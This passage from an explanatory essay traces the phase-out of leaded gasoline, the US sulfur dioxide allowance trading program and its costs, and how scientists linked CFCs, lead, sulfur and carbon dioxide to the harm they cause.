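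MTBE, an additive made from methanol, supplied part of the octane lost when lead was removed. By the end of the 1990s, it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the country (McGarity 2019, *MTBE*). The Clean Air Act required EPA to consider, before prohibiting an additive, whether emissions from the replacement would be as dangerous, but this check covered exhaust emissions, not leaks from storage tanks.

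### How much each rule contributed

Newell and Rogers attribute about 36 percent of the fall in gasoline lead between 1979 and 1988 to the limits on refineries, and most of the rest to the replacement of old cars. The limits kept more than half a million tons of lead out of the air. By 1981 gasoline lead had fallen to a level that replacing old cars alone would not have achieved until about 1987. These figures come from a draft by EPA enforcement staff, who had to guess what refiners would have done without the limits, so the split is approximate.

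It probably understates the converter's role. Refiners could accept strict limits in the 1980s partly because they were already producing, distributing and selling unleaded gasoline. The converter rule had made them build that supply system ten years earlier, for a reason that did not depend on the medical dispute.

### Japan and Europe

Japan phased out leaded gasoline faster than the United States, initially because of health concerns. In May 1970 doctors reported high levels of lead in people who lived near a busy Tokyo intersection. Follow-up tests cast doubt on the results, but the government had already ordered refiners to cut lead. Regular gasoline became unleaded in 1975, and by the early 1980s leaded fuel had almost disappeared. The health scare was only part of the reason, since Japan also tightened its exhaust limits from 1975 and its carmakers were fitting converters for American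 customers.

West Germany is a cleaner test because it limited lead long before its cars had converters. A 1971 law lowered the maximum to 0.4 grams per liter in 1972 and 0.15 grams in 1976. The 1976 limit is about 0.6 grams per gallon, a level that American leaded gasoline did not reach until 1985. A government could therefore remove most of the lead from gasoline on health grounds alone. But the limit then stayed at 0.15 grams for years, and drivers could not buy unleaded fuel.

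The converter came to Europe partly because European carmakers that exported to the United States had to meet its exhaust limits. Volvo introduced the three-way converter with an oxygen sensor on cars for California in the mid-1970s. When Germans became alarmed about dying forests in the early 1980s, their carmakers already knew how to build cleaner cars. French, Italian and British companies, which sold more small cars, objected that a converter would add too much to the price. The European Community required unleaded gasoline to be on sale everywhere by October 1989 and set exhaust limits for new cars from 1993 that in practice required converters. Its general ban on leaded gasoline followed in 2000.

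### The last 117 countries

In 2002 the UN Environment Programme, governments, oil companies, carmakers and campaigners formed the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles to end leaded gasoline in the 117 countries that still used it. The partnership arranged blood tests, advised refineries and brought officials together, but it had no power to compel anyone. Sub-Saharan Africa, where almost every country had sold leaded gasoline, stopped selling it by January 2006.

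Few cars in many of these countries had working converters, so the American sequence cannot explain what happened there. But by then officials could point to thirty years of experience elsewhere. EPA's *Implementer's Guide to Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline*, written for such governments in 1999, put the extra refining cost at half a cent to 2 cents per liter, less than drivers would save on maintenance. It also explained that old cars could use unleaded fuel, contrary to the common belief that only cars with converters could. A country could therefore stop emitting lead as soon as it changed its fuel, without waiting for a new fleet. Countries that imported their gasoline only had to order a different grade.

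Producers resisted the phase-out almost to the end. Innospec, by then the only remaining maker of the lead additive, admitted in 2010 that it had bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep them buying it. The last countries to give up leaded gasoline included Iraq, Yemen and, in 2021, Algeria, where the state owned the refineries.

### Aircraft without converters

Leaded gasoline can stay in use where engines have no catalytic converters, as it has in small piston-engine airplanes. The usual American aviation gasoline contains up to about 2.1 grams of lead per gallon, twenty times the limit for cars in 1986. In 2026 it is still the standard fuel for the country's roughly 170,000 piston aircraft. They emit several hundred tons of lead a year, which is far less than the 200,000 tons that went into gasoline in 1973 but is most of the lead now entering American air.

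Lead is harder to replace in aircraft fuel than in car fuel. High-performance aircraft engines need 100-octane fuel to prevent knock, which can destroy an engine during takeoff if it is severe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved an unleaded 100-octane fuel for piston airplanes in 2022, but few airports have sold it, and some owners reported damage to paint and fuel-tank sealant. Manufacturers worldwide deliver only about 2,000 piston aircraft a year, and replacing the American fleet at that rate would take some 85 years.

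The lack of a substitute only partly explains why aircraft still use leaded fuel. About two-thirds of the fleet could fly on lower-octane unleaded fuel, which has been on sale for years. Most of those aircraft use leaded fuel anyway, because a small airport typically has one tank for aviation gasoline and fills it with the grade every customer can use. Gas stations faced the same problem in 1974, until EPA ordered them to add a pump for unleaded gasoline.

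Congress has done nearly the reverse for aviation. After Santa Clara County in California stopped selling leaded fuel at its two airports in 2022, pilots' groups warned that others would follow and that someone would put the wrong fuel in an airplane. In 2023, EPA found that lead from aircraft that burn leaded fuel endangers public health, but the finding does not itself limit the fuel. A 2024 law required airports that had sold leaded fuel in 2022 to keep it available until the end of 2030, unless they offer an unleaded replacement that the FAA has approved for nearly all piston aircraft. California will ban the sale of leaded aviation fuel from 2031.

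## Cutting sulfur from power plants at low cost

Power companies could cut sulfur dioxide without replacing their plants, while getting lead out of American gasoline took new pumps and a gradual change of the whole car fleet. The companies could burn coal with less sulfur, remove sulfur dioxide from the smoke or run their dirtiest units less. In 1990, as Congress was drafting a cap on these emissions, the EPA expected the cuts to cost $2.3 billion to $5.9 billion a year. Most later estimates are between $0.5 billion and $2 billion a year.

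### Three ways to cut sulfur

Coal from the Powder River Basin, in Wyoming and Montana, contains less sulfur than coal from the other big American deposits and costs less to mine. To switch to it, a company needs a rail connection, has to get out of existing coal contracts and often has to modify boilers designed for eastern coal.

A scrubber lets a plant go on burning high-sulfur coal. It typically sprays the exhaust with a mixture of water and crushed limestone, which turns the sulfur dioxide into gypsum:

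2CaCO₃ + 2SO₂ + O₂ + 4H₂O → 2CaSO₄·2H₂O + 2CO₂

A limestone scrubber removes about 95 percent of the sulfur. The company has to pay for this large piece of equipment, the electricity to run it, a steady supply of limestone and somewhere to put the gypsum.

Running a dirty unit less requires spare capacity at a cleaner plant or customers who will use less electricity. Companies made little use of this option.

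The costs in the table are in 1995 dollars and come from *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, 2000). The shares come from *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012), a history of the US program by two economists.

| Method | Cost per ton of sulfur dioxide avoided | Share of cuts in the program's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Low-sulfur coal | About $120 for one more ton at the dirtiest plants in 1994 | 59%, plus 9% at units that also bought allowances |
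| Scrubber added to an existing plant | About $360 | 28% |
| Generating less | Much more than switching coal | 2%, from closing units |

Costs varied widely from plant to plant. At units that were already fairly clean, avoiding another ton of emissions would have cost more than $1,000 on average.

### Why carbon dioxide had no scrubber

Coal is mostly carbon, with sulfur as an impurity. Burning a ton of coal that is 3 percent sulfur and 65 percent carbon produces about 0.06 tons of sulfur dioxide and 2.4 tons of carbon dioxide, so a device that captured the carbon dioxide would have to remove forty times as much gas by weight.

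Carbon dioxide is also chemically harder to capture than sulfur dioxide. Limestone cannot absorb carbon dioxide from dry exhaust the way it absorbs sulfur dioxide, and a scrubber releases one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of sulfur dioxide it catches. Lime does absorb carbon dioxide, but manufacturers make lime by heating limestone, which gives off as much carbon dioxide as the lime can absorb. Engineers can capture carbon dioxide with other chemicals that they heat and reuse, but the heating takes a large share of the plant's energy. The power company must then compress and bury the gas. American power plants emitted 1.485 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to EnergyTech's *Hazy Shades of Progress*.

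### Coal jobs and a decade of delay

Members of Congress introduced more than 70 bills to cut sulfur dioxide from power plants during the 1980s, and none of them passed. The cheapest method, switching to low-sulfur coal, threatened the jobs of miners in states with high-sulfur coal. Congress had protected those miners in 1977 with a law that in effect required a scrubber on every new coal plant, which gave power companies little reason to bring in low-sulfur coal from Wyoming for those plants.

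Extending that approach to old plants would have been expensive. Carlson and colleagues cite estimates that a 1983 bill to force scrubbers on the 50 dirtiest plants would have cost $7.9 billion to $11.5 billion a year. A rule that let companies choose how to cut emissions would have cost much less, but more miners would have lost their jobs. Under either rule, midwestern utilities and their customers would have paid the most because they burned so much high-sulfur coal.

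Opponents could also argue for waiting, because Congress had ordered a ten-year study of acid rain in 1980. Works in Progress blames that study for a decade without political action. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, led the Senate's Democrats until 1989 and kept acid rain bills from a vote. His successor, George Mitchell, came from Maine, which lies downwind of the Midwest. Also in 1989, George H. W. Bush, who had promised to be an environmental president, replaced Reagan.

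### The program of 1990

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 were meant to cut yearly sulfur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. The first phase, from 1995, covered 263 generating units at the 110 dirtiest plants. From 2000 the program covered nearly every fossil-fuel power plant in the continental United States and capped their combined emissions at 8.95 million tons a year, about half their 1980 level.

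Schmalensee and Stavins report that officials had no credible estimates of the benefits of different targets for cutting sulfur. Officials chose the target largely because they thought costs would climb steeply beyond it. That choice is part of the reason the cuts cost so little.

Every year EPA gave plants allowances, each of which permitted one ton of sulfur dioxide emissions. The number depended on how much heat a generating unit's fuel had supplied annually in 1985–87. For every million British thermal units (Btu) of that heat, the unit received enough allowances to emit 2.5 pounds in the first phase and 1.2 pounds in the second. A unit that had burned 40 trillion Btu of coal a year would get 50,000 allowances annually in the first phase and 24,000 in the second. It could not earn more by burning more coal, because the reference years were already over.

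Companies could sell or bank their allowances, as refiners had done with lead, but they could not borrow from future years. Meters in the smokestacks measured emissions continuously, which gave EPA a check on companies' reports that it had lacked when refiners traded lead. In 1995 the meters recorded about 7 percent more sulfur dioxide than estimates based on fuel use, so metering made the cap stricter in practice by about that much. A company that emitted more than its allowances covered owed $2,000 for each excess ton, when an allowance cost about $100. Compliance was close to 100 percent.

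### A trade between two plants

Suppose plants A and B each emit 20,000 tons a year and each receive 10,000 allowances. Plant A can avoid up to 15,000 tons by switching to low-sulfur coal, at $100 a ton. Plant B is far from cheap low-sulfur coal and pays $400 for each ton it avoids. A sells 5,000 allowances to B for $250 each.

| | Tons cut | Cost of the cuts | Allowance trade | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
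| A, no trading | 10,000 | $1.0 million | none | $1.0 million |
| B, no trading | 10,000 | $4.0 million | none | $4.0 million |
| A, with trading | 15,000 | $1.5 million | receives $1.25 million | $0.25 million |
| B, with trading | 5,000 | $2.0 million | pays $1.25 million | $3.25 million |

The two plants together still emit 20,000 tons, but the cuts cost $3.5 million instead of $5 million, and each plant saves $750,000. If cutting a ton cost both plants the same amount, trading would save nothing.

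Who first receives the allowances doesn't change where cuts are cheapest. If B had received 15,000 allowances and A only 5,000, A would still cut 15,000 tons and B 5,000, but A would bear more of the cost. Congress could therefore distribute allowances to win support without weakening the cap and, if trading worked well, without raising the total cost.

If utilities had been required to buy their 8.95 million allowances at auction instead of receiving them free, they would have paid $5.2 billion to $6.8 billion a year at the prices EPA forecast, on top of the cost of cutting emissions. Congress also set aside 3.5 million bonus allowances for companies that installed scrubbers, explicitly to protect jobs in high-sulfur coal regions. Miners themselves received less. Byrd's proposal to compensate those who lost their jobs failed in the Senate by one vote, but Congress funded a smaller retraining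 program. The amendments as a whole passed the Senate 89 to 11 and the House 401 to 21.

A similar plan for carbon dioxide passed the House by only 219 to 212 in 2009, and the Senate abandoned its own version the next year. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute much of the difference to growing partisanship. The carbon plan also covered the whole economy, so free allowances for one industry could not have settled most of the objections.

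### Forecast and actual costs

Supporters of the program often compared the price of an allowance, about $100 in 1997, with an industry forecast of $1,500. Carlson and colleagues consider this comparison misleading because most forecasts referred to the stricter second phase, and because a low price does not show that trading caused the low costs. They estimated the second phase's costs themselves by studying how 734 generating units had responded to coal prices and emission limits from 1985 to 1994. The figures below are in 1995 dollars.

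| Estimate for the second phase | Total cost per year | Cost of the last ton |
|---|---|---|
| EPA in 1990 | $2.3–5.9 billion | $579–760 |
| Carlson and colleagues, using 1989 coal prices and technology | $1.90 billion | $560 |
| Carlson and colleagues, using 1995 coal prices and continued technical progress | $1.04 billion | $291 |

With 1989 prices and technology, their cost estimate for the last ton is close to EPA's range. EPA's forecast was therefore reasonable for 1989, but coal and technology then became cheaper. The agency also expected companies to add 37 scrubbers in the first phase, but they added 28. It did not foresee that the cost of scrubbing would fall by half. The $1.04 billion is a projection for 2010, and the rules changed before anyone could check it.

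Britain's state-owned electricity producer also overestimated the cost. It helped block action on acid rain by calling the cuts extremely expensive, but lowered its estimate under scrutiny in the 1980s.

Cheaper rail transport is much of the reason American sulfur cuts cost less than expected. A federal commission set freight rates until 1976. Laws that Congress passed in 1976 and 1980, for reasons unrelated to pollution, let railroads set their own rates and sign private contracts with customers. The average cost of shipping low-sulfur coal from the Powder River Basin to midwestern plants fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993, so some plants would have switched to it even without an acid rain law. Schmalensee and Stavins cite an estimate that rail deregulation produced about a third of the cuts in the program's early years.

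### How much trading saved

Carlson and colleagues projected that trading would eventually save $784 million a year compared with a rule that set the same emission rate for every plant, and about $1.6 billion compared with a rule that required more scrubbers. Roughly half of the larger saving would come from letting companies choose how to comply, which a limit on emission rates also allows.

In the first two years, trading seems to have saved nothing. Carlson and colleagues put actual costs at $832 million in 1995 and $910 million in 1996, slightly more than their estimates for a uniform emission rate. Companies were new to the market, and some state regulators favored scrubbers over cheaper methods. Cheap rail transport had also made costs more similar across the country, so there was less to gain from trading.

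In *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017) estimate savings of about $200 million for 2002, after the second phase had begun. They call this a lower bound because it covers 761 coal units in a single year and leaves out the value of banking. They also find that health damage was $2.1 billion, or 1.8 percent, higher than if every unit had kept to its own allowances, because plants in thinly populated western areas sold allowances to plants in the Midwest and East, where more people breathed the pollution. The two sums cover different sets of plants, so their difference is not the net value of trading.

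Schmalensee and Stavins are more favorable, citing savings of 15 to 90 percent over older kinds of regulation. The highest figures come from comparisons with rigid rules, such as compulsory scrubbers. Cheap coal and the freedom to choose a method probably lowered costs more than the allowance market did.

### Benefits that nobody had counted

Congress passed the program to protect lakes and forests, but these ecosystems recovered more slowly than scientists had expected. Schmalensee and Stavins put the ecological benefits at about $0.5 billion a year, in 2000 dollars, and the total benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion. Most of the total comes from reducing fine particles, which form when sulfur dioxide reacts in the air and can be inhaled deep into the lungs. Fewer deaths and illnesses account for roughly 90 percent of the benefits, and clearer air for most of the rest.

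Schmalensee and Stavins call this doing "the right thing for the wrong reason". The 1971 air-quality standards already aimed to protect health, so the main surprise was how large the health benefit was.

When the law passed in 1990, some studies estimated that its benefits would only equal its costs. By those estimates, cutting sulfur looked like a much worse bargain than cutting CFCs had in 1987. The large net benefits known today therefore cannot explain why Congress acted.

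### How the market collapsed

The 1990 law did not let EPA tighten the cap as evidence about fine particles accumulated. President George W. Bush proposed a stricter cap, but his bill failed in a Senate committee in March 2005. EPA then issued a rule that made plants in many eastern states surrender three allowances instead of one for each ton they emitted. Companies expected allowances to become scarce, and the price briefly passed $1,200 in 2005, up from $273 at EPA's 2004 auction.

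North Carolina, other states and several utilities sued. The Clean Air Act requires each state to stop emissions that keep other states from meeting air-quality standards. Under unlimited trading, a plant upwind of North Carolina could buy allowances from a distant state and keep polluting. A federal appeals court struck down the rule on 11 July 2008, and the price of an allowance fell that day from $315 to $115. In 2011 EPA completed a replacement rule that allowed only limited trading between states, and an allowance sold for 56 cents at the 2012 auction.

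Emissions kept falling after the market failed. Stricter health rules forced further cuts, and cheap natural gas displaced coal.

### Sulfur emissions today

American power plants emitted 15.9 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1990. EPA's *Power Plant Data Highlights* (2025) lists emissions of 5.17 million tons in 2010 and 0.60 million in 2024.

Emissions then rose in 2025. *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* (Reilly, 2026) reports that coal plants emitted 705,000 tons that year, 18 percent more than in 2024. The plants generated 13 percent more electricity as demand grew, partly because of data centers, and the Trump administration forced some plants to stay open past their retirement dates. Part of the increase may be an error. One Texas plant accounts for more than a tenth of the increase, and the plant's owner blames a broken monitor and EPA's rules for filling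 in missing data. The 2025 total is still less than a tenth of the 1990 cap, which no longer constrains the industry as a whole.

Europe had cut its sulfur emissions by 84 percent by 2021, and Britain and Sweden had cut theirs by 98 percent from their peaks in the 1970s. China's emissions fell by about two-thirds in little more than a decade, after the government set strict limits that forced power plants to install scrubbers. China's power plants now emit 2.1 million tonnes a year, according to *Exempted but emitting* (2026), a report by CREA, a research organization that campaigns for cleaner air.

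India's power plants emit 6.2 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, more than any other country's, although India has less than a fifth of China's coal capacity. In 2015 the government ordered every coal plant to meet sulfur limits by 2017. It extended the deadline four times, and in July 2025 it exempted 78 percent of the plants from installing scrubbers. Only about 12 percent of plants have them.

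The equipment is proven, but Outlook Business' *Why Government Has Eased Emission Norms for Thermal Power Plants* puts the total cost of India's scrubber program at $30 billion. Sailo (2025) reports that officials expect the exemption to lower the cost of electricity by 0.25 to 0.30 rupees (about a third of a US cent) per kilowatt-hour. Officials also argue that sulfur dioxide levels in Indian cities already meet the national standard and that scrubbers add to carbon dioxide emissions. CREA replies that city monitors miss the fine particles that form downwind, and that the extra carbon dioxide would equal the emissions from 3 gigawatts of coal plants in a 230-gigawatt fleet. It cites a peer-reviewed estimate that controlling sulfur at every Indian coal plant would prevent 124,000 early deaths a year.

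Companies do not always run the scrubbers they install. The Rajpura power plant has a scrubber, but it was out of operation in the latest public data. The two units with the highest estimated emissions within 300 kilometers of the Delhi region are both at this plant.

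## Tracing harm to its source

India's dispute over scrubbers is partly about how much harm sulfur does after it drifts away from the power plant. Opponents of controls have raised similar doubts about all four pollutants. They could deny that the pollutant caused the harm, or accept that it did and blame someone else's emissions. Even when scientists had answered both objections, the public could not always see the connection between the emissions and the harm.

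Governments agreed to a treaty limiting CFCs six months before scientists proved that CFCs caused the ozone hole.

### Explaining the ozone hole

In a 1974 paper, Molina and Rowland predicted that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Researchers soon found CFCs and chlorine monoxide there, as the theory required, but they could not show that ozone had declined. Estimates of the eventual loss also kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences put it at about 16 percent in 1979 and at 2 to 4 percent in 1984.

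In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but the software had flagged them as probable errors. No model had predicted so large a loss, and scientists proposed three explanations:

- Air poor in ozone was rising from below. If so, the hole should contain more of the gases that come from the ground, such as nitrous oxide.
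- Strong solar activity had produced nitrogen oxides that destroyed ozone. If so, the hole should contain more nitrogen dioxide.
- Chlorine from CFCs was destroying ozone. If so, the hole should contain far more chlorine monoxide than normal.

The chlorine explanation required new chemistry, because the reaction cycle known since 1974 depends on free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower stratosphere over Antarctica. MIT News credits the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon with first identifying the process that destroys ozone there. Most chlorine in that part of the stratosphere is in two compounds that do not attack ozone. These react on the surface of cloud particles to release chlorine gas (HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃), which spring sunlight splits into atoms. The atoms react with ozone to form oxygen and chlorine monoxide. Two chlorine monoxide molecules then join (ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂),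 and sunlight breaks the pair apart, freeing both chlorine atoms to attack more ozone.

In 1986, Solomon led an expedition to Antarctica that found high levels of reactive chlorine and little nitrogen dioxide. In August and September 1987, NASA flew a converted spy plane from southern Chile into the ozone hole. It measured low nitrous oxide, which meant the air had been sinking rather than rising. It also measured at least a hundred times the normal amount of chlorine monoxide. In late August, ozone inside the hole was still largely intact, but on the flight of 16 September, it fell sharply where chlorine monoxide rose.

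Governments signed the Montreal Protocol that same day, so the negotiators could not have used the result. Benedick later wrote that they had left the hole out of their deliberations because scientists could not yet explain it. The hole had still alarmed the public and revived interest in regulation. According to Dugoua, scientists attributed the hole to CFCs in March 1988, when the panel organized by NASA reported. The panel was more confident about Antarctica than about the smaller losses over populated regions, which it thought CFCs might have caused wholly or in part.

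### Lead in gasoline and lead in blood

Researchers had to show both that leaded gasoline raised lead levels in people's blood and that those levels were harmful. EPA issued its first health-based limit in 1973 without firm proof of either. In a 1983 ruling on a later limit, the federal appeals court in Washington said there had been "no firm evidence" of harm ten years earlier but that the evidence was now "compelling" (Environmental Law Reporter, 1983).

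Much of the new evidence came from a national health survey that ran from February 1976 to February 1980, while leaded gasoline use was falling. The Census Bureau chose 27,801 people, aged six months to 74 years, from 64 areas to represent the country. Survey staff asked 16,563 of them for blood, and 39 percent gave none. Schwartz and colleagues report that refusals did not vary with race, sex, income or how urban an area was, and that a separate study found no significant bias. The government's laboratory tested 9,933 samples for lead, according to LEAD Action News, a campaign newsletter.

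Average blood lead fell by 36.7 percent in those four years, from 15.8 to 10.0 micrograms per deciliter, according to preliminary figures from the CDC, the federal public health agency. Over the same period, the lead used in gasoline fell from 105,000 to 50,000 tons every six months.

A simultaneous fall in gasoline lead and blood lead does not prove that one caused the other, and the industry had long argued that car exhaust was not a major source of lead in blood. Schwartz and colleagues tested several other explanations for the decline in blood lead.

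| Other explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The survey visited different places at different times | Adjusting for location changed the estimated effect of gasoline by only about 5% |
| Children were eating less lead paint | Adults' blood lead fell by 37%, almost as much as children's 42% |
| Food contained less lead | Food surveys found no downward trend, and the analysis adjusted for lead in canned food |
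| Something else was declining steadily | Blood lead followed the previous month's gasoline sales most closely, and half the lead in blood disappears in about a month |

They estimated that every 100 metric tons of lead used in gasoline per day added about 2.14 micrograms per deciliter to blood lead. Average use was 426 tons a day, so gasoline contributed about 9 micrograms per deciliter, which they estimated was about 60 percent of the lead in Americans' blood.

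Because the estimate relies on national gasoline figures, it assigns everyone tested in the same month the same exposure, and another national trend could produce part of the effect. When Schwartz and colleagues added a steady time trend to the analysis, the effect of gasoline shrank by 23 percent.

An experiment in Turin avoided this problem. Lead from different mines contains different proportions of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights. In the late 1970s researchers changed the source of the lead in the region's gasoline, and the isotope proportions in residents' blood changed too. The researchers attributed at least 6 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood to gasoline. This was only a quarter of the total, because the residents got more lead from other sources than Americans did. The true figure was probably higher, because the proportions were still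 changing when the experiment ended.

Small refiners made a different objection in the 1983 case, arguing that they mostly served rural areas, so their lead did little harm to city children. The judges replied that, by the refiners' own figures, small refiners sold 23 percent of their output directly in urban areas and at least 16 percent of their leaded gasoline through pipelines that could carry it there. The court upheld the limit for all refiners, although it called EPA "sloppy" for not explaining the health basis for the number it had chosen.

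The harm from low levels of lead was harder to establish, because children with more lead in their blood were often poorer and had other disadvantages. In 1979 the physician Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth scored about four points lower on intelligence tests, after he adjusted for such differences. The court cited a later study that found a seven-point gap between children above and below roughly 12 micrograms per deciliter. EPA considered this research suggestive rather than conclusive. By 2013 the evidence was much stronger. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, report damage at 5 micrograms per deciliter and below, with no apparent safe level.

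### Whose sulfur fell where

Nobody could trace the chlorine over Antarctica to the company that made it, but regulators did not need to, because CFCs mix throughout the atmosphere and a ton does the same damage wherever it is released. Sulfur, by contrast, comes down within days wherever the wind carries it, so a government that wanted cleaner rain needed to know which of its neighbors to ask to cut emissions.

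European countries began a joint monitoring program, EMEP, in 1977. Its stations measured sulfur in air and rain, and governments reported their emissions. Modelers then used weather records to trace the paths of air parcels across Europe and calculate how much sulfur each parcel picked up and dropped. These calculations produced a source-receptor matrix, a table that estimates how much of each country's emissions lands in every other country.

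Each row of the matrix describes one receiving country. In this invented row, country A is small and lies downwind of two larger ones.

| Source | Sulfur emitted (tons) | Share that lands in A | Sulfur landing in A (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 50,000 | 30% | 15,000 |
| Country B | 500,000 | 6% | 30,000 |
| Country C | 2,000,000 | 2% | 40,000 |
| Unknown | | | 15,000 |
| Total | | | 100,000 |

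The sulfur falling on country A would drop by only 15 percent if A stopped emitting it, but by 20 percent if country C halved its emissions. Still, cutting a ton in A helps A fifteen times as much as cutting a ton in C, so A could not reasonably ask its neighbors to act while doing nothing itself.

The matrix is a calculation. The stations could check its totals but not each country's share, because a rain gauge can't record where the sulfur came from. The method also assumes that halving emissions halves the sulfur that lands. Critics doubted this, because the reactions that make acid can run short of other chemicals they need. In 1983 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found no evidence of a large departure from that assumption in eastern North America.

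The first European sulfur treaty required every party to make the same 30 percent cut, regardless of these shares. Governments first used the matrix to set different targets for different countries in the second treaty, in 1994. By then they had also mapped how much acid each area's soil and water could tolerate.

### What the American acid rain study found

Some of the evidence that acid could ruin a lake came from an experiment. Starting in 1976, Canadian scientists led by David Schindler gradually added sulfuric acid to a small lake in Ontario. As the pH fell from 6.8 toward 5, the small animals that the trout ate disappeared, and the trout starved and stopped reproducing.

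Researchers in the American study that Congress had ordered in 1980 tried to measure the damage nationwide, at a cost of roughly half a billion dollars. They found that about 4 percent of lakes in the sensitive regions, or some 1,200 lakes, were acidic. Acid rain was the main cause in about three-quarters of them, and natural acids from decaying plants explained most of the others. The researchers also found damage to red spruce on high mountains, but no general decline of forests and no measurable harm to crops.

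The study attributed harm more clearly than anything available in 1980, but it showed less damage than many people had feared, so both sides could quote it. Congress passed the acid rain program in October 1990, and the study's final assessment came out the following year.

### How scientists established human influence on the climate

The source of the extra carbon dioxide is well established. Carbon from fossil fuels is so old that it contains no carbon-14, a radioactive isotope that decays over thousands of years. As fossil carbon enters the air, it dilutes the carbon-14 already there. Oxygen levels in the air are also falling, as expected if the extra carbon dioxide comes from burning fuel.

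It was harder to show that this gas had already warmed the planet, because temperatures also vary naturally. Researchers compare the observed pattern of warming with the patterns that climate models produce for each possible cause:

observed change = a × (pattern from human causes) + b × (pattern from sun and volcanoes) + natural variation

They estimate a and b from the data. If a is clearly above zero, human influence is detectable, and if it is close to one, the models' estimate of its size is about right. Researchers can tell the patterns apart because a brighter sun would warm both the upper and lower atmosphere, while greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere. Instruments have recorded the greenhouse pattern.

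The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses this research, became more confident with each report.

| Year | Conclusion about human influence |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Clear detection unlikely for a decade or more |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a "discernible" influence |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely (at least 66%) caused most recent warming |
| 2007 | Very likely (at least 90%) |
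| 2013 | Human influence extremely likely (at least 95%) the main cause since 1951 |
| 2021 | "Unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet |

Researchers can also estimate how warming changes the odds of a particular disaster. A 2004 study concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of a heat wave like the one that killed tens of thousands of Europeans in 2003.

Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere as CFCs do, so researchers don't need to trace each country's emissions to particular places to know that every large emitter contributes to warming. Yet global fossil-fuel emissions rose by about 60 percent between 1990 and 2021, while the evidence that humans were warming the climate went from tentative to unequivocal.

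### What the public could see

Solomon attributes much of the difference to visibility. In a talk reported by MIT News, she said CFCs were phased out "because of us", since people could find the source in their own medicine cabinets and stop buying it. This fits the American switch away from CFC sprays in the 1970s but explains less about refrigerants and solvents, because research on substitutes that consumers never saw grew about as fast as research on other substitutes.

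Lead in people's bodies was hard to detect until laboratories could measure it cheaply in blood. In 1925 Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal use before anyone noticed. The industry called the lead in people's bodies normal, but according to Needleman and Gee, independent scientists later showed that it was hundreds of times the preindustrial amount.

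People can also misjudge the cause of visible damage. In the early 1980s many West Germans believed that acid rain was killing their forests, and in 1983 the government ordered deep sulfur cuts at power plants. The widespread die-off they feared never happened, and later research attributed the damage to drought, poor soils and other pollutants as well as sulfur. The cuts were still worth making for people's health.

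### Why proof was neither necessary nor sufficient

A government can justify cutting a pollutant without proof that it causes the harm. The cut is worth making if the probability that the pollutant is the cause, times the benefit of the cut if it is, exceeds the cost. On EPA's figures, the United States would gain about $65 for every dollar it spent cutting CFCs, even if it acted alone. The cut was therefore worthwhile if there was more than about a 1-in-65 chance that CFCs were causing the harm, and by 1987 the evidence supported a much higher probability.

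Under the Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that the United States would receive 4 cents of benefit per dollar of cost. Their estimate already assumed that carbon dioxide causes warming, so stronger proof that humans caused the warming could not make the treaty a good bargain, though larger estimates of the damage could. Proof also does not remove the temptation to free ride, since a government can fully accept the science and still prefer that other countries pay.

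The D.C. Circuit had ruled in the Ethyl case that American law did not require proof either. But in 1983 the same court held that EPA had to make a reasonable effort to find the facts and could not regulate on a guess.

Proof of harm mattered most when doubt was the main obstacle left. The blood survey helped stop the Reagan administration from relaxing the lead limits in 1982, by which time refiners already knew how to make unleaded gasoline. The findings of March 1988 undermined the case for stopping at a 50 percent cut in CFCs, and chemical companies were already working on replacements.

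Controls can also produce the evidence for stricter controls. The use of lead in gasoline halved during the four years of the blood survey, and researchers saw blood lead fall with it. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions does not produce evidence as quickly, because temperatures do not fall when emissions do. A government that halved its emissions would have to use climate models to estimate how much warming it had prevented.

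## Whether those who pay are those who suffer

People who accept that a pollutant does harm may still refuse to pay for controls if the harm falls on someone else. Harm can be close to those who pay in space (in their own country or town), in time (within their lifetimes) or in social position (to people like them or people with political influence). When it is close, voters have a personal reason to accept higher prices, and politicians can hope for credit while they are still in office.

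Suppose that cutting lead and cutting carbon dioxide each prevent $1,000 of harm worldwide. For lead, 90 percent of the benefit stays in the country that makes the cut, and 90 percent of that arrives within 30 years, so today's voters gain $810. For carbon dioxide, 10 percent stays in the country and 20 percent of that arrives within 30 years, so they gain $20. These percentages are invented to illustrate how the effects of distance and delay multiply.

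### Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's four kinds of state

The political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta used nearness in space to predict how governments behave in negotiations. Their paper *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994) sorts states by ecological vulnerability, meaning how much the pollution damages them, and by the cost of cuts as a share of national income.

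| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low abatement cost | Bystander | Pusher |
| High abatement cost | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers should demand the strictest rules and draggers the weakest, with the other two groups in between. A state can change groups if abatement becomes cheaper or its people learn they are more exposed than they thought.

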